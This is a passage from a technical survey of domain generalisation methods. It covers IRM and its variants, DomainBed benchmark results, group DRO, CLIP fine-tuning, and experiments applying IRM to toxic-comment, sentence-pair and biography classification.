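*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) addresses the difficulty of solving the original two-level problem. Each domain has its own head, and the model averages the heads' outputs to make a prediction. Training adjusts each head in turn to reduce the loss in its own domain while the others stay fixed. If training reaches a point where no head can improve, the average head is optimal in every domain, which is IRM's constraint. The paper reports accuracy similar to or better than that of IRMv1 on Arjovsky and colleagues' Coloured MNIST domains, with less variation between runs.

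The argument requires that the heads' weights be unbounded, but training may then never converge. For example, suppose a model uses only colour, with squared loss, and the best average of the two heads' weights is 0.6 for the first domain and 0.8 for the second. Training raises the second head's weight to bring the average up to 0.8 and lowers the first head's weight to bring it back to 0.6, so the two weights move apart indefinitely. If the weights must stay between −2 and 2, the second stops at 2 and the first at −0.8. Their average is 0.6, so the model still relies on colour, with the weight that is best for the domain where colour is less reliable.

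### The information bottleneck version

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add a penalty on the amount of information in the representation. In practice they penalize its variance:

$$\min_\Phi \ \sum_d \left[ R^d(\Phi) + \lambda\, (\text{IRMv1 penalty})_d \right] + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi(X))$$

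The extra term is meant for problems in which the intended feature completely determines the label. In such problems, a model that uses only an animal's shape and one that uses both shape and grass can each classify every training image correctly and satisfy IRM's condition. The shape-only model has a simpler output, so the bottleneck favours it.

It does not repair the two-bit failure if it applies to the model's output. Every predictor that IRMv1 accepts there has E[f²] = E[fY], so half its mean squared error is ½(1 − V), where V is the variance of its output. Adding γV leaves

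$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\gamma - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) V$$

If γ is below ½, the objective favours the predictor with the largest variance, which uses both digit and colour. If γ is above ½, it favours the constant zero predictor. The digit rule has an intermediate variance, so the objective never favours it.

Evidence from other researchers on the bottleneck version is mixed. Huh and Baidya found that it did significantly worse than MRI on their own image task, in which the model should use shape and ignore texture. But *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2024) found that, of the variants it compared, the bottleneck version's probabilities varied least in accuracy between domains.

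That paper also reports that the variants gain accuracy in new domains but lose it in the training domains, and takes this as a sign that they have not learned invariant features. This inference is too strong, because a loss of training accuracy is evidence of failure only when the intended feature could have predicted the label as well as the nuisance attribute does. On Coloured MNIST, a perfect digit rule is 10 points less accurate in training than the best predictor that uses colour, so a model that learned the invariant feature would also lose training accuracy.

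### Later changes to the penalty

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) replaces IRMv1's approximation with meta-learning, which trains a model according to how well it performs after a further update. In ten trials on Coloured MNIST, the method's predictions stayed stable across test domains, while those of IRMv1 and its variants got worse as the test domain differed more from the training domains.

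Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is a Total Variation Model*, interpret the squared derivative in IRMv1 as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. They propose another form based on the derivative's absolute value. In image restoration, where total variation is common, the absolute form removes noise while keeping sharp edges, and they argue that it similarly allows a wider class of risk functions.

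Using the absolute derivative instead of the squared one changes how strongly the objective penalizes small and large violations, which may help with training. But if the head stays fixed at 1, as in IRMv1, the absolute derivative is zero exactly when the squared one is. With a very large λ, both penalties therefore allow the same predictors, including the one that relies on colour in the two-bit example.

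In a 2025 follow-up, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier that is adjusted during training. Training alternates between lowering the total objective and strengthening the penalty. They report that this beats the 2024 version in most of their experiments. Huh and Baidya's results with an augmented Lagrangian give some independent reason to expect adjusting the multiplier to help, although they tested it on IRMv1 and MRI, not on the total variation penalty.

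## Which methods do best in large benchmark comparisons?

On most photograph benchmarks, IRM, CORAL, DANN and domain MixUp score about the same as, or somewhat worse than, well-tuned ERM. They look better in comparisons that report worst-group accuracy, but there they compete with simpler methods that use the same attribute labels. Since about 2021, the largest gains have come from pretraining and data augmentation.

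### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested new methods with different networks and tuning procedures, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a better method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under the same conditions. Its first release included nine methods and seven image datasets.

| Dataset | What differs between domains |
|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label |
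| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits, from 0° to 75° |
| PACS | Style: photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | The photograph collection that supplied the image |
| Office-Home | Style: art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap |
| DomainNet | Style: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |

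The procedure is the same for every method and dataset:

1. Set one domain aside for testing and train on the others.
2. Train 20 networks, each with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ.
3. Use a fixed rule to select one of the 20, and measure its accuracy on the test domain.
4. Do the same with each of the other domains as the test domain, and average the results.
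5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices, to measure how much luck in the search affects the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. For the five datasets that were not MNIST variants, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and applied standard augmentations, including random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

They compared three rules for step 3:

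- **Training-domain validation** selects the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** tests each combination of settings by training without one of the training domains and measuring accuracy on it. The combination with the best average then gets a new network, trained on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation** selects the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, because a developer would not have those images.

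The next table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Domain MixUp | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |

None of the eight alternatives to ERM beat its average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning contributed, and they note that the earlier methods might improve with the same changes.

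Some differences between methods are larger on individual datasets than on average. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 5.5 points below ERM on DomainNet (35.7% versus 41.2%), which accounts for most of the gap between their averages. DANN was 1.3 points better than ERM on VLCS but about 2 points worse on Office-Home and 3 points worse on DomainNet.

Later papers give slightly different figures, apparently from a later version of DomainBed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 86.2% for CORAL on PACS, 85.5% for ERM, 84.6% for MixUp, 83.7% for DANN and 83.5% for IRM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives averages of 64.6% for CORAL, 63.4% for MixUp and 62.6% for DANN over the five datasets other than the MNIST variants. CORAL still has a small lead over MixUp and DANN in both papers.

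Tables assembled from several papers need more caution. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), ERM scores 44.0% on DomainNet and CORAL scores 41.5%. The CORAL, DANN and MixUp figures match those in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, but the ERM figure is almost 3 points higher than in DomainBed's first release. ERM was probably run with a different set-up from the other methods, so the gap is weak evidence that CORAL lowers accuracy.

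### Why selection without test data matters

The choice of model-selection rule matters most on Coloured MNIST. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With test-domain validation, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM therefore has a large advantage only if the developer can tune it on data from the test domain.

We can explain these scores using the rates from the original problem. Colour agrees with the label in 80%, 90% and 10% of images in the three domains, and DomainBed tests on each domain in turn.

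| Test domain: colour agrees with label | Training domains | Better rule on the pooled training data | Accuracy of that rule at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% and 10% | Digit | 75% |
| 90% | 80% and 10% | Digit | 75% |
| 10% | 80% and 90% | Colour | 10% |

The average is 53%, close to the score of every method under training-domain validation. When the training domains include the one with the reversed correlation, the correlations nearly cancel, and ERM learns to use the digit. IRM is needed only in the last row. There, a network that uses colour is more accurate on held-out training images than one that uses the digit, so the selection rule picks a network that uses colour even if one of the 20 IRM networks has learned to use the digit.

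ERM scored only 34.2% and IRM 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, although this procedure seems better suited to the problem because it tests each combination of settings on a new domain. In the last row, cross-validation trains on the 80% domain and tests on the 90% domain, or the reverse, so colour still looks like the better feature.

In the other two rows, the rule trains on a single domain where colour strongly predicts the label and tests on one where the correlation is reversed. A network that learns well from the first domain gets about 10% accuracy on the second, while one that learns nothing gets 50%. The rule therefore favours settings that barely train the network. If it selects such settings in both rows, the expected average is (50 + 50 + 10)/3, or 37%, which is close to the actual scores.

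Training-domain validation is reasonable when the test domain resembles the training domains, and leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is reasonable when all the domains are random draws from the same source. Coloured MNIST violates both assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model.

Test-domain validation shows roughly what a method could achieve if the problem of model selection were solved. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test domain and did not use the validation images to decide when to stop training. Under this rule, IRM's overall average is 0.3 points above ERM's, but only because of Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 68.9% and ERM 70.7%, so better selection would not have made IRM competitive on them.

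### Results by type of shift

DomainBed mixes several kinds of shift, so it can't show which methods suit which kind. Wiles and colleagues separated spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift, and trained over 85,000 models on the six datasets described earlier. They compared 19 methods:

- five network architectures: three sizes of ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and a simple fully connected network (MLP)
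- four kinds of hand-designed augmentation, including the crops and flips that are standard for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
- one learned augmentation, CycleGAN
- five domain generalisation methods: IRM, CORAL, DANN, domain MixUp and SagNet
- two methods that adapt to difficult examples or new domains
- pretraining on ImageNet, and one other method for learning representations.

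CycleGAN is a network that translates images from one style to another. Here, it learns to change only the nuisance attribute, for example by turning a red heart blue. It can then generate images with the combinations of label and attribute that are rare in the training data.

Wiles and colleagues present most of their results as charts, so the table gives rankings rather than accuracies.

| Shift | Best methods across datasets | Other methods that helped | Domain generalisation methods |
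|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | Pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | Little gain |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation | Some gain from most of them |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | CycleGAN, other augmentations | Consistent gain from DANN |

DANN was generally the best of the domain generalisation methods, but these methods were rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation.

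This pattern fits the theory. Matching features across attribute values discards information about the label when the label and attribute are correlated, as they are under spurious correlation but not under the other two shifts. CycleGAN doesn't have this problem because it changes the data instead of restricting the features.

The results also varied between datasets. On tumour images from unseen hospitals (Camelyon17), augmentation and DANN did best, and pretraining did not help. On camera-trap images from unseen locations (iWildCam), the ViT and the MLP did best. Each location has its own mix of species, which may be one reason matching features across locations did not do best there.

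Augmentation helps when it imitates the way the nuisance attribute varies. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets where object colour was the nuisance attribute, but they reduced accuracy on the tumour images, perhaps because the colour of a stained cell carries information about the disease. On smaller training sets, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

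Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues conclude that researchers have made progress over ERM. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In DomainBed, ERM on photographs already includes pretraining and augmentation, while Wiles and colleagues count these as separate methods and compare them with a ResNet that has neither. Only Wiles and colleagues measured what these two techniques contribute, but both studies found that a domain generalisation penalty adds little.

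The ResNet baseline includes oversampling of rare combinations of label and attribute, so it already uses the attribute labels. The small gains from domain generalisation methods are relative to this baseline, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who has those labels.

The tumour and camera-trap data come from WILDS, Koh and colleagues' benchmark of shifts from real applications, such as a new hospital or satellite images of a new country. In their experiments on unseen data, Wiles and colleagues used the hospitals and camera locations that WILDS sets aside for testing. They also note that the largest improvements on WILDS came from larger models and better augmentation.

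On these two datasets, neither selecting models on data from the training domains nor selecting them on separate validation domains was consistently better, and the methods ranked similarly either way. The choice of selection data therefore matters less here than on Coloured MNIST, where the correlation reverses at test time.

### Group DRO and balanced data

A developer who has attribute labels can use them to form groups instead of domains. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss:

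$$\min_f \ \max_{y,\,a} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid Y = y, A = a\right]$$

Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with higher losses. Coloured MNIST has four groups, one for each combination of label and colour. Predicting from colour is always wrong in the two groups where colour and label disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Predicting from the digit is right 75% of the time in every group, so group DRO favours the digit.

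DRO's performance depends heavily on the choice of groups. DomainBed's version uses whole domains as groups, and it had the lowest average of the nine methods under training-domain validation, at 65.5%. On Coloured MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both of the original training domains. Groups reveal that colour is unreliable only if they separate the examples where it gives the wrong label from the majority.

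An even simpler method is to balance the groups, by reweighting them or discarding examples from the larger ones, and then use ERM. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) first trains a network normally, then retrains the last layer on a balanced set. The next table shows figures from *SAGE* (2026), which compares methods on photographs with labelled attributes. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background. In CelebA, the label is whether a person has blond hair and the attribute is gender.

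| Method | Waterbirds: worst group, average | CelebA: worst group, average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2%, 90.8% | 44.6%, 95.5% |
| Group DRO | 89.9%, 92.0% | 88.9%, 93.9% |
| DFR | 92.9%, 93.3% | 88.3%, 91.3% |

These gains are far larger than any in DomainBed. On CelebA, group DRO doubles worst-group accuracy and lowers average accuracy by less than 2 points. ERM has the highest average there, so it would have ranked first in a comparison that reported only averages.

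The results for DFR suggest that ordinary training often learns the useful features but gives them too little weight in the last layer. DFR retrains only that layer, which could not recover the features if they were missing. It uses group labels from the validation set for training, so it needs attribute labels for only some of the data.

### Do IRM, CORAL and DANN improve worst-group accuracy?

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared the methods on worst-group accuracy while testing their own new method. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs. Spawrious consists of computer-generated pictures of dogs, with each breed shown on certain backgrounds in training and on others at test.

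| Method | Sampling | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | As in the training data | 25% | 24% | 84% | 55% |
| IRM | Equal per domain | 65% | 84% | 86% | 35% |
| CORAL | Equal per domain | 59% | 85% | 86% | 54% |
| DANN | Equal per domain | 66% | 85% | 88% | 55% |
| Class-conditional DANN | Equal per domain | 21% | 85% | 85% | 48% |
| Group DRO | Equal per group | 64% | 86% | 90% | 54% |

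On the first two datasets, most of the methods seem to improve greatly on ERM. But ERM was the only method that sampled examples in their original proportions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the sampling. ERM's 24% score on Waterbirds also varied widely between runs and is about 50 points below its score in *SAGE*. Medina and colleagues changed the proportions of the groups in their version of Waterbirds, which may have made the problem harder for ERM.

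Medina and colleagues' method trains one classifier to predict the label and another to predict the nuisance attribute, and penalizes overlap between the parts of the image that the two rely on. In their tests of 11 ways to measure the overlap, sampling mattered much more than the choice of measure. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on validation data was between 16% and 53% with ordinary sampling and between 80% and 86% with equal sampling from each group. On Coloured MNIST, the ranges were 0% to 22% and 55% to 68%. The main comparison doesn't include ERM with equal sampling from each group, so it doesn't show whether the penalty itself improves accuracy.

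Medina and colleagues' model selection also helps to explain the results on Coloured MNIST. They averaged each model's overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy on validation data, and chose the model with the highest result. In the pooled training data, the colour rule has 85% overall accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, which average to 42.5%, while the digit rule scores 75% on both. This criterion therefore ranks the digit rule higher without using any test data, whereas training-domain validation in DomainBed ranks the colour rule higher. It could select a DANN model that uses the digit, if one was trained, even though DANN's penalty also allows models that use colour.

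Papers in this area commonly select models by worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this for every method it compares, including those designed to work without attribute labels. The comparison is fair, but the results may be too optimistic for a developer whose validation set lacks attribute labels.

On the hard version of Spawrious, the penalty methods DANN and CORAL scored about the same as ERM, and IRM scored 20 points lower. Reweighting could not help either, because the test images combine breeds and backgrounds that never appear together in training. Medina and colleagues' own method reached 66%, but its results varied by almost 9 points between runs.

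Results for IRM also vary between studies. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 76% for IRM on the version of Waterbirds in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background, compared with 84% in Medina and colleagues' version. IRM's accuracy fell to 57% when every training image had the usual background. Differences in how the two studies form domains, sample examples and tune networks could each explain part of the gap between 76% and 84%.

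Group DRO is a safer first choice than IRM or DANN when attribute labels are available for the training data. In Medina and colleagues' comparison, it matched or beat the best of the older methods on Waterbirds and both versions of Spawrious, and was close behind on Coloured MNIST. It also doesn't need the spurious correlation to vary in strength across domains.

### Large pretrained models

Most recent comparisons start from much larger pretrained models than DomainBed's ResNet-50. CLIP is a common choice. It learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images to give an image and its caption similar features. It can classify images "zero-shot", without further training, by comparing each image's features with those of the class names.

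Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned a version of CLIP on five of DomainBed's datasets, leaving out the two MNIST variants. To measure how well CLIP matched each image with its correct label before fine-tuning, they used the cosine similarity between the features of the image and those of the label's text. They discarded test images with a similarity below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They divided the rest into well-aligned images (similarity above 0.21) and poorly aligned ones.

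| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Model parameter averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on all domains, including the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL again performed about as well as ERM, and both did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite useful pretrained features, and requiring those features to match across domains does not prevent this. The three better methods limit this overwriting in different ways. Model parameter averaging takes the average of the network's weights over the course of training, MIRO keeps the features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the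 original ones and also constrains the outputs.

Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended for each method instead of searching for the best ones, so the half-point difference between ERM and CORAL is weak evidence that either method is better. The comparison leaves out IRM, DANN and MixUp.

ERM's disadvantage depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that ERM scored 74.3% on the same five datasets, above zero-shot CLIP's 70.3% but below CLIPood's 78.6%. Training only a linear head avoids overwriting the pretrained features. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear head on a CLIP model averaged 96.7% on PACS. ERM reached 85.2% on PACS in Teterwak and colleagues' experiment, which used a CLIP model of the same size but trained on a different collection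 of images. With a larger CLIP model, the linear head reached 98.6%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

The same paper proposes a method that gives the model information about the domain instead of hiding it. This method beat the linear head in most tests, but the gain was small or absent with the largest models. An image's style helps to interpret its contents, so discarding all information about the domain is not always desirable. A nuisance attribute such as the background is different, because the concern is that the model will use it as evidence for the label.

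*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) similarly found that leading methods designed for pretrained models often perform only about as well as a linear head, or worse, when the pretrained model is already strong. MIRO, for example, lost its advantage on one kind of vision transformer. The paper reports that only its own method kept a clear advantage on every model tested, a claim that needs independent confirmation.

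These high scores may not show that models can generalise to new domains. Web image collections contain many sketches and cartoons, so a "new" domain in PACS may be familiar from pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for using pretrained weights for this reason. Teterwak and colleagues found that having a similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly, whereas alignment between image and label predicted it well. Fine-tuning mostly helped with images that CLIP already matched well to their labels.

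Camera-trap images remain difficult even for these models. On Terra Incognita, CLIPood reached 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model also trained on images from the test location. ERM and CORAL scored about 39%, below the 47% and 46% they reached with a ResNet-50 in DomainBed. The two studies tuned their networks differently, but the result shows that a larger pretrained model does not guarantee high accuracy at unfamiliar locations.

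The overall ranking has therefore changed, mainly because newer methods have overtaken older ones. ERM and CORAL still perform similarly, and methods that preserve pretrained features do better than both. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) likewise concludes that conventional domain generalisation methods have not consistently beaten ERM, but that combining several models has produced large gains.

### Do the benchmarks test for harmful correlations?

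ERM's strong results may be due as much to the benchmarks as to the methods. In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern appears because spurious correlations don't change in the test domains in ways that would hurt the model. If every feature that helps in training also helps at test, a method that discards some of them can only lose accuracy.

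Coloured MNIST shows the opposite pattern, since the colour rule beats the digit rule in training but does far worse at test. In DomainBed's other datasets, the domain mostly changes how the images look. Results on those datasets are good evidence about how methods handle new image styles, but weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a correlation that reverses at test.

A benchmark's average accuracy can also hide harmful correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that accuracy on the line can result from pooling different kinds of test example. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for failures that the pooled average hides. When the attribute is known, worst-group accuracy can also reveal such failures, as the results for CelebA show. Galstyan and colleagues also argue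 that a single accuracy figure is not enough, and they divide a model's error into components to show why a method fails.

The choice of label can affect the results as much as the choice of method. On dSprites, every method succeeded when Wiles and colleagues made colour the label and shape the nuisance attribute, presumably because colour is so easy to detect. With a different choice of attributes, the same methods could have looked useless. A developer can therefore learn more from a small test with the actual label and nuisance attribute than from a method's average rank.

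Some problems do suit the older methods. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predicted the severity of a damaging vibration in drilling equipment from one-minute sequences of surface measurements. They treated each well as a domain and tested on wells left out of training. An adversarial method similar to DANN improved on the baseline by 10%, IRM improved on it by 8%, and the detection rate for severe events rose from 20% to 60%. The measurements differ from well to well, but their physical link to the vibration should be similar everywhere, and both methods rely on such a stable relationship. This is only one application, but it shows that a method with an average rank on photographs can still be useful when its assumptions fit the problem.

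## How well do these methods work on text and in reward models?

On text, IRM has beaten ERM mainly when researchers built the training domains so that one known attribute predicted the label better in some domains than in others. The gains were small when researchers trained a whole language network and larger when they trained only a linear head on fixed features. There is less evidence on reward models, which score a language model's answers, and the most detailed study did not test whether invariance removes a preference for long or flattering answers.

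### Toxic comments

A nuisance attribute in text can be hard to detect, because a comment can be about Muslims without containing the word "Muslim". Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested IRM on such an attribute in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020). They used news-site comments that annotators had labeled for toxicity and for whether they were about particular groups of people. About 28% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a classifier could learn to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity.

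Adragna and colleagues sampled the comments to imitate Coloured MNIST. Whether a comment was about the group matched whether it was toxic in 80% of comments in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A pretrained network turned each comment into a vector, and the classifier was a logistic regression on that vector. The last column of the table gives the difference in error rates between comments about the group and other comments, averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments. It would be zero if the predictions satisfied class-conditional independence.

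| Comments about | Accuracy, training domains: ERM, IRM | Accuracy, test: ERM, IRM | Difference in error rates, test: ERM, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3%, 80.6% | 48.2%, 58.1% | 49.6, 29.8 points |
| Muslims | 84.7%, 81.1% | 48.6%, 57.0% | 48.8, 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4%, 78.7% | 55.7%, 60.5% | 38.2, 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0%, 80.3% | 63.0%, 62.5% | 26.9, 25.0 points |

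IRM was 5 to 10 points more accurate on the test domain for three of the four groups. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that completely ignored the attribute would reach about 80% accuracy, so IRM closed less than a third of the gap. They chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy on the test domain, which a developer could not do.

To find out what IRM used instead of the attribute, Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler vectors, either the sum or the mean of a comment's word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. IRM scored 62.3% at test with the sum and 50.0% with the mean, so they conclude that it had been predicting toxicity from comment length. Length may be a stable predictor on these news sites, but it does not cause toxicity and might fail as a predictor on a site that limits comment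 length.

Another possible explanation is that IRMv1 collapsed to a constant output when given the mean, which would explain why IRM also scored 50% on the training domains. The mean still reflects which words a comment contains, so it probably carries some stable evidence of toxicity that IRM failed to use.

### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The standard datasets contain spurious correlations. For example, a second sentence with a negation often contradicts the first, and one that shares many words with the first is often implied by it. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on these correlations in increasingly realistic settings.

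In a toy problem with sentences of one or two letters, IRM reached 100% test accuracy, compared with 0% for ERM. BERT, a pretrained language network, was then trained on real sentence pairs with an artificial token in front of the second sentence. The token matched the label in 70% of pairs in one training domain and 90% in the other. When the token never matched the label at test, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a network trained without the tokens scored 88.9%. The sentences themselves predicted the label better than the token did, so ERM relied only partly on the token, which left IRM little room to improve on ERM.

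The final experiments used correlations that were already in the data. To build the domains, Dranker and colleagues needed to know which examples fitted the correlation:

1. Train a model that sees only the biased features, such as the second sentence without the first.
2. Set aside the examples on which this model is unsure.
3. Divide the rest into those it labels correctly and those it labels wrongly.
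4. Sample two domains in which it is right on 70% and 90% of these examples.

The table groups results by whether the biased features point to the correct label. The word-overlap figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Biased features | Second sentence only: ERM, IRM | Word overlap: ERM, IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Point to the correct label | 97.4%, 91.4% | 96.7%, 95.4% |
| Give no clear answer | 84.5%, 82.6% | 85.2%, 83.8% |
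| Point to a wrong label | 62.6%, 65.1% | 62.7%, 64.1% |

IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on the examples where the biased features are misleading, but its scores there varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. It did no better than ERM on two separate test sets that other researchers designed to expose such biases.

The way the domains were built may have contributed to this. Dranker and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less often on the misleading examples. One domain had about twice as many of these as the other, so its labels were probably noisier. If so, even features that captured the meaning of both sentences would correspond to different label probabilities in the two domains, and IRM would penalize a model for using them.

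IRM did best when the training set was large and the biased features appeared in most examples and correlated strongly with the label. With less data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy. This failure also appears on the training domains, so a developer can detect it without test data.

### Three ways to create the correlation

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) argues that IRM's mixed record on text depends largely on whether the domains expose the unwanted correlation. It cites WILDS, where IRM had no consistent advantage on tasks that included text. It also says that Dranker and colleagues found little benefit when a dataset's natural genres served as domains. However, the main experiments in the Dranker study all use constructed domains.

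Their own experiments use DistilBERT, a small pretrained language network, to turn each text into 768 numbers. The network stays frozen, and ERM and IRMv1 each train only a linear head, so any difference in results comes from the training objective. They created a spurious correlation in three ways:

- **The label determines the attribute.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% and 90% of texts in the training domains and never at test.
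- **A hidden variable affects both.** This variable influenced the label and the inserted word. The word misreported the variable in 1% and 10% of texts in the training domains and always at test.
- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property, such as a review's star rating or a text's length, went with the label in 70% and 90% of cases in the training domains and never at test.

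Each method was tested on three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and classifying a plot summary as a thriller or a romance. The table gives test accuracy.

| Source of the correlation | Book reviews: ERM, IRM | News topics: ERM, IRM | Film genres: ERM, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
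| Hidden variable | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the correlation reversed, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on new texts from the training domains. It also worked on predicting film genre from summaries, an anti-causal task because the genre shapes the summary. However, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in every domain, and they warn that IRM's condition would conflict with accurate prediction if class rates differed.

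These gains are much larger than those of Dranker and colleagues, but the set-up favours IRM. The model is linear and only one attribute changes, so two domains are enough to meet the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for their linear model. Ordinary collections of text probably differ in many attributes at once. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on the reversed test data.

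Label noise also affects how IRM compares with ERM. The experiments in which the inserted words depended on the label used different shares of wrong training labels. On news topics without added noise, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM scored 73.3% at the chosen λ of 100. With 25% of the labels wrong, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. On the other two tasks, IRM was ahead even without added noise, and ERM again fell steeply as the noise increased. Noise makes the original text less predictive of the label, so using the inserted word does more to reduce ERM's training error.

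The results for the hidden variable need to be replicated. In the search that Grunenwald and colleagues used to choose λ, ERM beat every IRM setting on all three of these tasks, although the paper's text describes IRM as consistently better. ERM never scored below 73% on them in the search, but it scored between 24% and 62% in the main results. The two sets of experiments must have differed in a way the paper does not explain.

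They also varied how much the correlation differed between the training domains. IRM improved on ERM even when the difference was small, and it tended to do better as the difference grew, as it did on Coloured MNIST.

### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues are closer to ordinary text. The first uses Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, to predict a person's profession. Each task pairs a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. Grunenwald and colleagues sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and never in the test data. They did not tell the model each person's gender directly, but names and pronouns often reveal it.

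Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised mean test accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar pairs (58.4% to 85.3%). For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

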